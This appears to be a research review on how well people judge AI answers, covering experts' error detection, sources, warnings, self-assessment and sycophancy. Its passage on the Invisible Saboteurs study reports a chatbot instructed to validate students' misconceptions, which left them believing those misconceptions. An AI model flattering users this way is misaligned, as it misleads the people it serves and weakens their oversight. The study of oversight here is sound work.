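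Self-rated experience is a doubtful measure of expertise. Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight relative beginners a five-question quiz on machine learning, then asked them to debug a machine-learning program with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had planted three problems in the program. The performance of the repaired program correlated very strongly with the quiz score (0.93) but not with how much experience people said they had. Eight people are far too few to trust the exact figure, but the result suggests that a short test may be a better way to choose judges than asking them how much they know.

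Bo and colleagues also distinguished participants who led ChatGPT, by forming a hypothesis and asking about it, from those who followed it, by asking something like "What is wrong with this code?" and acting on the reply. Four of the five best performers led in at least half of their turns. People who followed were more likely to accept bad suggestions, while people who led were more likely to ignore good ones. Leading is also risky for someone whose hypothesis is wrong. One participant asked for code to rescale the input variables, which this type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without mentioning this.

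### When experienced people score worse

In the studies so far, knowing the subject has helped or at least done no harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the opposite. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online participant pool to decide whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. Everyone first completed the same short training module. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had set the correct answers.

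Participants judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4. The advice was a verdict, either alone or with a written reason, highlighted text or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 80% of the time. Tutors and non-tutors did about equally well without AI, but non-tutors did better with it because tutors more often overrode correct advice.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
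|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected (detection rate) | 30% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected (false alarm rate) | 18% | 11% |

(The figures with AI are averages over the four ways of presenting the advice.)

Other researchers have found similar resistance among experienced people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The problem was milder in the trivia tournament, where one strong team tended to ignore good AI answers and one weak team tended to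 accept bad ones.

The tutors did no better than the others without AI, so they weren't more expert at this particular task, and their results don't show that expertise makes people worse at working with AI. The rates in the table give almost the same sensitivity for both groups, a d′ of about 0.4. Both groups leaned towards accepting the advice, but the tutors had a lower cut-off, with c at about 0.7 compared with 1.0 for non-tutors. The tutors therefore caught more errors because they rejected more advice of every kind. Their experience seems to have made them more willing to disagree, but no better at telling when the advice was wrong.

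The answers participants gave without AI suggest that they would have caught more of its errors by answering first and then flagging every disagreement. On the questions where the AI's advice would have been wrong, tutors working alone were right 48% of the time and non-tutors 46%, so this method would have caught nearly half of the errors. After seeing the advice, tutors caught 30% and non-tutors 20%. The method would also have raised more false alarms, 25% for tutors and 22% for non-tutors, but d′ would still have been higher, between 0.6 and 0.7. Seeing the AI's advice first apparently made both groups somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

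Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that uses independent answers in this way. A person and an AI each decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with data from ten earlier experiments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, but people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it in only 34% of cases. People who did well without AI were not systematically more or less willing to take advice than those who did badly.

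### The judge who always agrees

The result for tutors conflicts much less than it seems to with the idea that oversight needs knowledgeable people, because Chen and colleagues' accuracy scores measure how often a judge's final answers are right, not how many of the AI's errors the judge catches. If an AI gets 90 out of 100 yes/no questions right and a judge agrees with every answer, the judge is also right 90 times but catches none of the 10 errors.

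Another judge has a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so they catch 5 of the 10 wrong answers and reject 9 of the 90 right ones. On a yes/no question, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one, so this judge keeps 81 of the AI's right answers and corrects 5 of its errors, for a score of 86. Despite catching half of the errors, they score four points lower than the judge who never checked anything.

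In general, with w as the share of wrong answers, d as the detection rate and f as the false alarm rate, the accuracy of the AI and the judge together is

(1 − w)(1 − f) + wd.

The judge improves on the AI's own accuracy, 1 − w, only if wd is greater than (1 − w)f. With these rates, that happens when the AI gets more than one answer in six wrong. If the AI's error rate falls below that while the judge stays the same, the judge lowers accuracy, even though they still catch half of the errors.

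Team accuracy is therefore different from a judge's value as an overseer, because it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The judge who checks misses 5 errors and raises 9 false alarms, while the one who always agrees misses 10 errors and raises no false alarms. Checking is thus worthwhile if missing an error is more than 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right answer, which may not be true for an AI that drafts emails but almost certainly is for one that prescribes drugs.

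An overseer can also pass the 14 rejected answers to someone who knows the subject, instead of replacing each one with its opposite. If the expert checks all 14 and settles them correctly, 95 of the 100 final answers are right. The judge who always agrees passes nothing to the expert, so the score stays at 90.

Per 100 pieces of advice, the tutors caught about two more errors than the non-tutors and rejected about six more right answers. They would be the better overseers if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer. But because the two groups had the same d′, an organisation could probably get much the same result by telling the non-tutors to be more suspicious.

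Some researchers already recommend measuring oversight in this way. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem, where the overseer must pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who used two differently designed AI systems were about equally accurate overall, but one design led them to act on weaker evidence, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

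### Experience in medical imaging

Medicine offers a better test of expertise than the tutor study, because experience there means years of practice at the task the AI performs. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were actually part of the experiment, and 12 were wrong.

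| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones. General suspicion explained the tutors' result, but it can't explain this one, because the very experienced group was also slightly more accurate when the suggestions were right. They seem to have been better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Even so, when the suggestions were wrong, they were wrong more than half the time.

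Nine readers of brain scans showed a similar pattern in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On some scans, the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable. When they saw the AI's false alarms, the figure fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and didn't change for very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback also reduced accuracy more among radiography students (9.6%) than among qualified radiographers (4.3%).

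A radiologist can see the whole image, but someone checking a long research report has to find the evidence as well as judge it, and even specialists struggle to do this. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Each had published in their field as first author and could pick the reports they felt most confident about. Huang and colleagues hid test claims among the real ones, and four in five of these test claims contained an inserted error. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Even if they mislabelled every sound test claim, they must also have mislabelled almost a quarter of the faulty ones.

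The experts did much better in later rounds, when an AI agent challenged existing labels with evidence and they decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, 90.9% of the labels on the test claims were correct. The experts' knowledge of their fields had presumably changed little, but they no longer had to do all of the searching themselves. Checking a single claim in such a report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds.

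## Why do wrong answers persuade learners, and what helps them notice?

Researchers have blamed missed errors on factors such as long replies, confident wording and chatbots that agree with whatever the user already thinks. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and testing the remedy also tests the explanation. For example, if long replies make errors harder to notice, shorter replies should make them easier to spot.

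A remedy that makes learners accept fewer wrong answers may only have made them more suspicious, so its effect on right answers matters too.

### Long replies and short ones

In the follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues, the less wordy chatbot made errors of logic easier to detect but did not lead learners to consult other sources more often. That makes sense if length mainly hides errors that are visible in the reply itself. Suppose a chatbot says that a test found no significant difference between two groups and concludes that the groups are the same. A careful reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, and sees it more easily when the reply is short. But to catch a false fact or a wrong formula, the reader has to consult another source.

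A small study suggests that replies can also be too short. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 working adults to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes/no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so it no longer matched the analysis.

| Length of the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
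|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.3 |

(The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and d′ follows from them.)

Participants did no better than chance with short answers. Perhaps a short analysis gives the reader too little to compare with the conclusion, while a long one is tiring to follow. But the seven wrong answers were split across all three lengths, so each rate in the middle column is based on very few questions, some of which may have been harder. The confidence intervals for the three detection rates also overlap.

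The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' finding. The longest answer in the study was 150 words, which is short for a chatbot, so an answer considered "less wordy" in one experiment could well be considered "long" in the other.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers. These might help people spot mistakes, since a wrong answer needs a faulty justification. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

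Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower threshold for accepting answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that many people don't engage closely with an explanation and instead treat its fluency, or its mere presence, as a sign of quality. They also suspect that chatbots explain themselves by default because human raters prefer longer answers.

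Sources had a more useful effect. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

Contradictions within an explanation helped too. An explanation might list three Summer Olympics in Paris and two in Tokyo, then conclude that Tokyo has hosted more. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or when there was none. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, and nobody can count on a chatbot, least of all a strong one, to contradict itself when it is wrong.

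Sources help only if they are real and relevant and somebody reads them. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely clicked on links and that AI search engines often cited inaccurate sources. Participants were also more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when a reply had an explanation, sources or both, so a link that nobody opens could easily do more harm than good.

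### Doubt attached to every answer

If confident wording persuades people, a chatbot could express doubt instead. Whether this helps people find errors depends on when the chatbot does so.

Suppose a share w of a chatbot's answers is wrong, and the chatbot attaches a warning to a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. Among the answers with a warning, the share that is wrong is

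wa / [wa + (1 − w)b].

If every answer carries the warning, a and b are both 1 and the expression reduces to w, the overall share of wrong answers, so the learner knows no more about any particular answer than before.

In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, about 7% of GPT-4's feedback contained errors, or roughly 70 pieces in every 1,000. A warning on every piece wouldn't help a learner decide which ones to check. If the chatbot instead warned about 60% of the wrong pieces and 10% of the right ones, it would mark 135 pieces, 42 of them wrong. A marked piece would then have a 31% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one about 3%. A learner who checked only the marked pieces would review about a seventh of the feedback, and that seventh would contain 60% of the errors. This works only if the chatbot warns more often when it is wrong.

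A constant warning can still change behaviour by lowering the judge's cut-off. It could also improve judgement indirectly by prompting people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted, but only if they are able to check them.

Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The drop could as easily reflect general distrust as better judgement, and some learners may have given up good help along with bad. The researchers concluded that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to keep working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

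Signals that flag only some content have had mixed results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an AI system for scholarly questions, cites a laboratory study in which highlighting based on the model's confidence helped people catch errors.

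A larger comparison found less benefit. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to receive GPT-4o's advice either unchanged or in one of three modified forms. One form highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, another added a disclaimer, and the third implied the answer without stating it. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice that could be good or bad, and then answered again.

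All three forms tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, possibly because it marks uncertainty about words rather than claims. A true sentence can be highlighted because "large" and "big" were about equally likely, while a false sentence can go unmarked because the model gave each word a high probability.

### Agreement with the user

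Some learners in the statistics lesson checked a chatbot's reply only when it contradicted what they already believed. These learners would not check a reply that agreed with their mistakes. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its user sycophancy.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's tendency to validate users' ideas affected 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to improve a faulty model with a chatbot's help, then did the same with a second model and a second chatbot. The researchers had planted four problems in each model, such as a failure to shuffle the data before splitting it. They instructed one chatbot to validate the student's ideas, while the other tended to correct misconceptions. The two chatbots performed about equally well on questions that contained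 no misconception.

Before they started, students wrote down their own theories about what was wrong, which the agreeable chatbot could then agree with. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but the two chatbots gave them different advice.

| | More sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, as a share of interactions | 47.4% | 3% |
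| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy of beliefs | No significant change | Improved |

(The improvement is in the F1 score, which combines how many true cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. Fixing all four problems would count as 100%.)

The researchers measured understanding with 12 statements about the task, which students rated from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after using each chatbot. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students' ratings moved toward the correct answers, especially on statements they had been wrong about. With the more sycophantic one, their misconceptions stayed about as strong as before. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the corrections seem to have changed students' confidence more than their judgments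 of which statements were true.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference. Seven described one related to agreement, such as a lack of alternative ideas. Five noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. The paper reports that 71% detected no difference, but that figure includes the five who noticed a difference other than the sycophancy. Only half of the students noticed no difference at all.

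Students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for the poorer results, thinking they had asked the wrong questions. One student who had followed the more sycophantic chatbot through several rounds of irrelevant code said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Students did notice some differences, though, and rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much the model had improved.

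This is good evidence that agreement makes errors harder to notice, but the less sycophantic chatbot did not make students better judges. It gave better advice to mistaken students partly because a hidden AI model compared their messages with the solutions and passed on any misconceptions it found. The agreeable chatbot received the same information but was instructed to validate students anyway. An overseer can't use this method when nobody knows the solutions.

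Learners can also reject a valid correction. Because the data had only six features, one student was sure that a model was not overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The less sycophantic chatbot told the student directly that this was wrong. The student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

An assistant can argue against the user's view without knowing who is right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI assistant gave reasons against its own recommendation when a user's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. Overreliance among people with high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and rejection of good advice among people with low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. In effect, the assistant moved each person's threshold for accepting advice towards the middle. This is more promising than making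 everyone more suspicious, but the figures don't show how many trusting users were talked out of good advice, because the rejection figure covers only people with low trust.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a similar message on 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. At three points, a randomly chosen group saw a message warning them that Maddox could make mistakes and asking them to think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a message that only asked them to read it carefully.

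Warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time spent on each step.

The experiment did not measure whether pupils could detect errors, because Maddox's hints were prewritten and contained none. More requests for hints might mean that pupils were thinking harder about the guidance, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. The requests are hard to read as distrust, since the extra hints also came from Maddox, whom the pupils had just been warned about.

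In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

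General warnings are meant to reduce trust, but less trust isn't always better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it answered correctly and worse on questions it got wrong. Lowering everyone's trust would probably reduce mistakes when the chatbot is wrong but increase them when it is right.

The disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is an exception. It was the only one of the three modifications that improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed the advice when it was better than their own answer and otherwise kept their own. The improvement appeared only on the LSAT questions.

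This fits the idea that a constant warning helps when it prompts a check people can carry out. Anyone can reread a logic question and compare the advice with the text, but someone looking at a photograph of a jar can't verify a count of 856 jellybeans. Participants had also already committed to their own answer, so they had something to compare the advice with. I expect the same disclaimer would help much less if someone couldn't attempt the question.

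 The difference between the two tasks could have other causes, but a warning is an unlikely substitute for being able to check.

### Practice in criticism

Training can go beyond a warning and show learners what to look for. In the physics labs that Borse and colleagues studied, groups prepared for about 30 minutes, some by solving a simpler problem and others by criticising an AI solution to it. The questions guiding the critique covered five aspects of a solution: how it described the problem, which physics it used, how it applied that physics, the mathematics, and whether the steps followed logically. Even during this preparation, some groups picked out the graph to verify before accepting the solution.

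That habit seems to have carried over to the harder problem, where several of these groups pointed out the missing integration. Others noticed that the solution didn't clearly define the rolling angle, or that it used notation before introducing it.

Groups that had only solved a problem were often cautious about AI in general, but those that accepted the flawed solution uncritically tended to be fairly confident in it. This may be why general warnings have so little effect. People can agree that AI makes mistakes without suspecting the answer in front of them. Practice in criticism gave the other groups specific things to be suspicious of.

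The small number of groups is one reason for caution, and the study's design gives two more. All of the groups rated the final solution on the same five aspects that the guiding questions covered, so those who had practised with the questions may partly have learned which answers the researchers wanted. The groups also had no sound solution to judge, so a group that had learned to find fault with everything would have produced much the same results, at least if its complaints were sensible.

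The workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested was broader. It lasted two hours and explained how chatbots produce text and why fluent replies can be wrong. Pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot on science problems that the workshop hadn't covered.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts that the researchers suggested, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. We would expect this pattern if the workshop helped pupils tell good prompts from vague ones, but the direct measure of that ability, d′, is inconclusive. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

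The workshop may also have made unnecessary suspicion less harmful. Pupils who hadn't attended scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop, presumably because they wrote better replacements. The equivalent for a judge would be questioning a correct answer in a way that leads back to it.

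The school timetable determined which whole classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start. The researchers also inferred the quality of the chatbot's replies from the type of prompt, without seeing the conversations. The pupils' better judgements of correctness are therefore only indirect evidence that they would catch a false statement.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

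The table ranks the remedies within each group by strength of evidence. It omits less sycophantic chatbots because they change the advice rather than the person judging it, and the warning about Maddox because nobody measured whether people detected wrong answers.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs of better discrimination** | | |
| Clickable sources | Kim and colleagues: preregistered experiment, 308 adults | Less reliance on wrong answers, more on right ones |
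| Disclaimer beside the advice | *To Rely or Not to Rely?*: preregistered, randomised, 400 adults | More appropriate reliance on one of two tasks |
| Workshop on chatbot use | Clerc and colleagues: 116 pupils, assigned by class | Fewer vague prompts accepted; gain in d′ not significant |
| Guided criticism | Borse and colleagues: 24 groups, assigned by lab section | Objections closer to experts'; no detection or false alarm rates |
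| Shorter replies | Li and colleagues: quasi-experimental | More errors of logic detected; very short answers may not help |
| **Mostly more suspicion, or unclear** | | |
| Highlighting or implied answers | *To Rely or Not to Rely?*: same experiment | Less reliance on bad advice and on good advice |
| Text about ChatGPT's limits | Puppart and Aru: randomised, school students | No significant drop in wrong answers adopted; more right ones ignored |
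| Constant expressions of doubt | Li and colleagues: quasi-experimental | Fewer wrong answers adopted; mixed effects on learning |

Explanations matched to a user's trust don't fit neatly into either group, since they make some people more suspicious and others less.

Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones is harder than making them more suspicious. The best-supported method is to give them sources, but that works only if someone else has already established the facts. A student can check a textbook, while someone judging an AI's original research may have nothing comparable. This makes practice in criticism more relevant to oversight than the thin evidence for it would suggest. A randomised experiment that mixed sound and flawed solutions would show whether such practice helps.

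## Do learners know how well they are judging?

People who judge AI answers tend to overestimate how well they are doing, but so do people who work without AI. In one experiment, people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT got about 13 out of 20 right and thought they had got about 17. People without it got about 10 right and thought they had got almost 14.

This matters for oversight because judges who feel sure of their wrong verdicts won't pass them to an expert.

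### Confidence in what?

A student who doubts a chatbot's answer can still be confident in their own verdict on it. Suppose they have to accept or reject a chatbot's proof, and they think it has a 10% chance of being right. They should reject it, and they can be 90% sure of that verdict. Their verdict is uncertain only when the proof seems about as likely to be right as wrong, and that is when they should ask for help.

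The student may also come away believing they could now write such a proof alone. This belief about what they have learned can be wrong even if the proof was sound and the student was right to accept it. It affects oversight less directly, by influencing whether the student feels competent to check the next answer.

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence in several of these senses. In the first study, 246 adults answered 20 LSAT logical reasoning questions with ChatGPT open beside each one, and they had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards they estimated three scores.

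| Score out of 20 | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | About 18 | 13.7 |
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 |

(The actual score for ChatGPT alone is an average over 100 runs. The one for people without ChatGPT comes from 3,543 other people who took the same test in an earlier study, so that comparison is rougher.)

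Participants overestimated both ChatGPT's performance and their own. They correctly expected ChatGPT to score higher alone than they had scored with it, but the actual difference was small. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and taking the answer without examining it.

### The same mistake without AI

The first study had no group of its own working without AI, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT caused the overestimation. The second study included 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who didn't.

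| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The last row gives the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. It is the chance that a person was more confident in one of their right answers, chosen at random, than in one of their wrong answers, also chosen at random, with ties counting as half. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right has an AUC of 0.5, and someone who is always more confident when right has an AUC of 1.

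ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves no more than people without it. Confidence was about equally informative in both groups, but people were only slightly more confident when they were right. For about one in five ChatGPT users, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

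People's confidence in their wrong answers was almost 10 points higher with ChatGPT than without it. An organisation that reviewed only verdicts below a fixed level of confidence would therefore probably miss more errors from people using AI.

To rule out a lack of effort, Fernandes and colleagues offered everyone in the second study a bonus if their estimate was close to their real score. Participants still overestimated their scores by nearly four points. This is weak evidence that payment can't help, because the bonus was only 50 pence and the study had no unpaid group for comparison. But participants evidently didn't find it easy to judge themselves accurately, even when they wanted to.

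### Do the least skilled overestimate the most?

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overestimate their performance the most, while people who do well overestimate it less or even underestimate it. If AI strengthened this effect, the worst judges would be the least likely to ask for help.

Fernandes and colleagues tested for the effect with a statistical model. In terms of z, the bell-curve function used to calculate d′, the model says that

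z(share a person thinks they got right) = [z(share they can expect to get right) + b] / σ.

Here b is a general tendency to overestimate. If σ is 1, everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount on this scale. If σ is greater than 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones do.

In the first study, σ was about 1.0 for people with ChatGPT and 1.8 for the earlier sample without it. In the second study, the figures were 1.1 and 1.5. With the model's estimates of b and σ, the formula gives the following predictions.

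| Expected share right | First study, without AI | First study, with ChatGPT | Second study, without AI | Second study, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% | 56% | 54% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 90% |

In the first study, someone who gets 80% right would underestimate their score by 7 points without AI and overestimate it by 10 with ChatGPT. In the second study, which has the better comparison group, the predicted errors in self-assessment with and without AI never differ by more than 5 points. So the relation between skill and overestimation may be weaker with AI, but not by enough to matter much when choosing judges.

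Popular accounts overstated this finding. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, wrote that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. In the first study, though, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because everyone in the top group scored 16 and could overestimate by at most 4. Unlike the raw averages, the model accounts for this limit.

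### Knowing more about AI

The Finnish research institute HIIT went further in its news item about the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. It described "a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger Effect", because people who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident.

The scores do not show that people who were better at the logic questions overestimated themselves more, as a true reversal would require. The finding about AI literacy concerns a different skill. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. These participants' actual scores were no better or worse than other people's.

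The literacy measure was also self-reported, so people who overrate themselves on one question may also overrate themselves on the next. Among the school pupils Clerc and colleagues studied, self-rated AI skill predicted neither how pupils used the chatbot nor how well they did on the task. Self-rated AI literacy, like self-rated experience, therefore seems a poor basis for choosing overseers, but these findings do not show that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges.

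In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves people's work faster than it improves their understanding, and that people then judge themselves by their work. Koch rejects another popular reading, that AI simply amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect. The experiment fits Koch's account fairly well, since ChatGPT users' scores and self-estimates rose together.

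Koch also argues that using AI can make people less accurate at assessing themselves. The second study doesn't support this claim, because people without AI were just as inaccurate. Koch's summary of the experiment omits this comparison. As Koch acknowledges, the direct evidence comes from only a few kinds of task, so AI may still make self-assessment less accurate in others.

### Beliefs about learning

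The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes learners overconfident about what they have learned. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support for students in a second computing course. Generative AI made students more confident in their learning than one of the other two did, but it led to the worst quiz results of the three.

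Two randomised experiments from the same year found no such overconfidence. Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, had students practise introductory statistics and then predict their scores on a test they would take without help. Students who had AI available throughout practice predicted lower scores than students who had no AI. Perhaps needing the AI so often showed them how little they could do alone.

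In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. On average, they underestimated their test scores. The groups that had practised with and without AI did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged themselves. The AUC was 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had practised with the basic assistant.

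These AUCs are higher than the 0.62 from the LSAT questions, but the difference may have more to do with the task than with AI. Someone adding two fractions can usually tell whether they know the method, whereas a wrong answer to a logic question can seem as convincing as the right one. Many of the things an overseer has to judge are more like the logic question.

Some groups in the experiment also saw messages between exercises about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. The messages roughly halved the odds of their asking the assistant for a complete answer, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged themselves. People can apparently learn to rely on AI less without getting better at telling when they are wrong.

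Having to produce an answer may do more to help people judge their own understanding. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) compared three ways of studying a text: rereading it, reading a study guide written by ChatGPT, and filling in blanks in such a guide. Filling in blanks did not raise overall test scores, but it reduced overconfidence and helped people tell which texts they understood better. Trying to fill in a blank immediately shows people what they don't know, which reading a fluent summary doesn't. This is another reason for judges to attempt a question before they see the AI's answer.

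### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An overseer who is unsure also has to decline to give a verdict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on how AI advice affects this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The groups with AI could choose whether to ask for advice in the first four experiments, and were shown it automatically in the fifth.

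In some groups, each right answer earned 10 cents, each wrong answer cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
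| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the unpaid groups of the last experiment, the AI's advice reduced the share of questions people got right from 27% to 7%, so some people must have given up right answers, or good guesses, for the AI's wrong ones. People with AI also felt surer of themselves. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence among unpaid participants was 30 out of 100 for those without AI and 76 for those with it.

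With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, paid participants without AI got 27% of questions right and about 34% wrong, losing 0.7 cents per question. With AI, they got 14% right and about 79% wrong, losing 6.5 cents per question. Payment made people somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but they still answered far more often than they should have.

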